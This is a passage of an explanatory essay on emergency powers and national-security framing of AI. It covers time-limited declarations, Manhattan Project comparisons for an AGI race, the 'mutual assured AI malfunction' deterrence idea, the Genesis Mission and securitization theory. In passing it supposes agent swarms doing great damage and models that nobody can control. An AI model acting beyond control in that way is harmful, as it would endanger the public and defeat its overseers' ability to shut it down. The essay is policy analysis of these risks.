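Supporters of a switch would lose very little by accepting an end date, because they want speed at the start, and a vote two weeks later doesn't slow anyone down on the first day. The requirement for independent findings is harder to reconcile with speed, because a swarm of agents could do great damage while a technical body was still meeting. A law could let an official act at once on weaker evidence, but only for a few days, and require independent findings for anything longer.

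However, a dangerous model doesn't become safe when an emergency declaration lapses. If a legislature failed to vote, the company could switch the model back on. Climate change poses the same problem over a longer period, and in both cases emergency powers work better as a bridge to ordinary law than as a substitute for it. For AI, a regulator could use the two weeks before the declaration lapses to decide whether the model should run again, and on what conditions.

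### Emergencies that speed things up

The New Republic likens the technologists' 2023 call for a pause to the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. But Einstein's letter asked the government to speed up nuclear research, and it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the first atomic bombs.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also called for long-term government contracts for AI companies and top priority for their supplies under a system based on the Defense Production Act. Biden had used the same law to require the companies to report on safety. The commission offered little evidence that China was running such a program.

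Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang objected in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) that China would not stand by while the United States built something that might give it permanent dominance. A project of this size needs enormous data centres, which satellites can see and a rival could hack or even bomb. Rushing would also make losing control of the AI more likely. The paper predicted that the threat of sabotage would deter every country from rushing to build superintelligence, and called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". Relying on this deterrence is risky, because a government would have to judge how close its rival was, and a wrong guess could start a war.

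Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman made a related argument in "The Manhattan Trap" (2024). They reasoned that if superintelligence would be decisive enough to justify a race, it would also give rivals a reason to attack, and the leader would have little time to make it safe.

The original Manhattan Project also shows how hard such a programme is to stop. By late 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left because the reason for the work had gone, but almost everyone else stayed.

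Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it by executive order in November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data to train AI for scientific research, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. This is much less than the commission had asked for. The mission aims to use AI in science rather than to reach AGI before China, and only Congress, not an executive order, can provide new money. It is also far from wartime mobilization, though the Manhattan Project took less than 1 per cent of American war spending.

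Trump's other policies have mostly pushed in the same direction. His 2025 energy emergency can speed up power stations for data centres, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* describes it as having no natural time limit. The AI policy framework his administration released in March 2026 called for faster deployment of AI and asked Congress to override state AI laws, according to The Progressive. Yet three months later the administration blocked access to Anthropic's models, so national security can evidently be used to justify either speeding up AI or restricting it.

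### A threat to whom?

Securitization theory helps explain this. A speaker who presents something as an existential threat has to say whose existence is at stake. In 2009 Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver used the term "macrosecuritization" for claims about groups larger than a nation, such as civilization or humanity. The political scientist Nathan Sears later argued that much of the reason states so rarely act on threats to humanity is that rivalry leads each great power to see the danger as coming from the others.

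People can draw both conclusions from the same fact about AI. Suppose a new model can break into almost any computer network. If the danger is that China will get one first, it makes sense to build faster, keep the research secret and restrict chip exports. If the danger is that nobody can control such a model, it matters much less who builds it, and the sensible policies are shared limits, inspections and a treaty. The commission's report belongs to the first kind of argument, and the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction to the second.

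States can also securitize AI for domestic reasons. Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that China's central government had presented AI as a matter of national security partly to get local governments, companies and researchers to support its plans.

Sanders wants international agreements against superintelligence, which suit a threat to humanity. But he calls AI a "national emergency", the term American law uses for powers a president uses to protect the United States. A president who accepted the label could use it to justify a race with China instead.

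The record of treating a weapon as a threat to humanity is discouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. Rivals can still agree on narrower measures that serve each side's own interests. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A government that fears only China and one that fears AI itself would both want to prevent the theft of powerful models, hear quickly about accidents in other countries, and be able to shut down their own systems.
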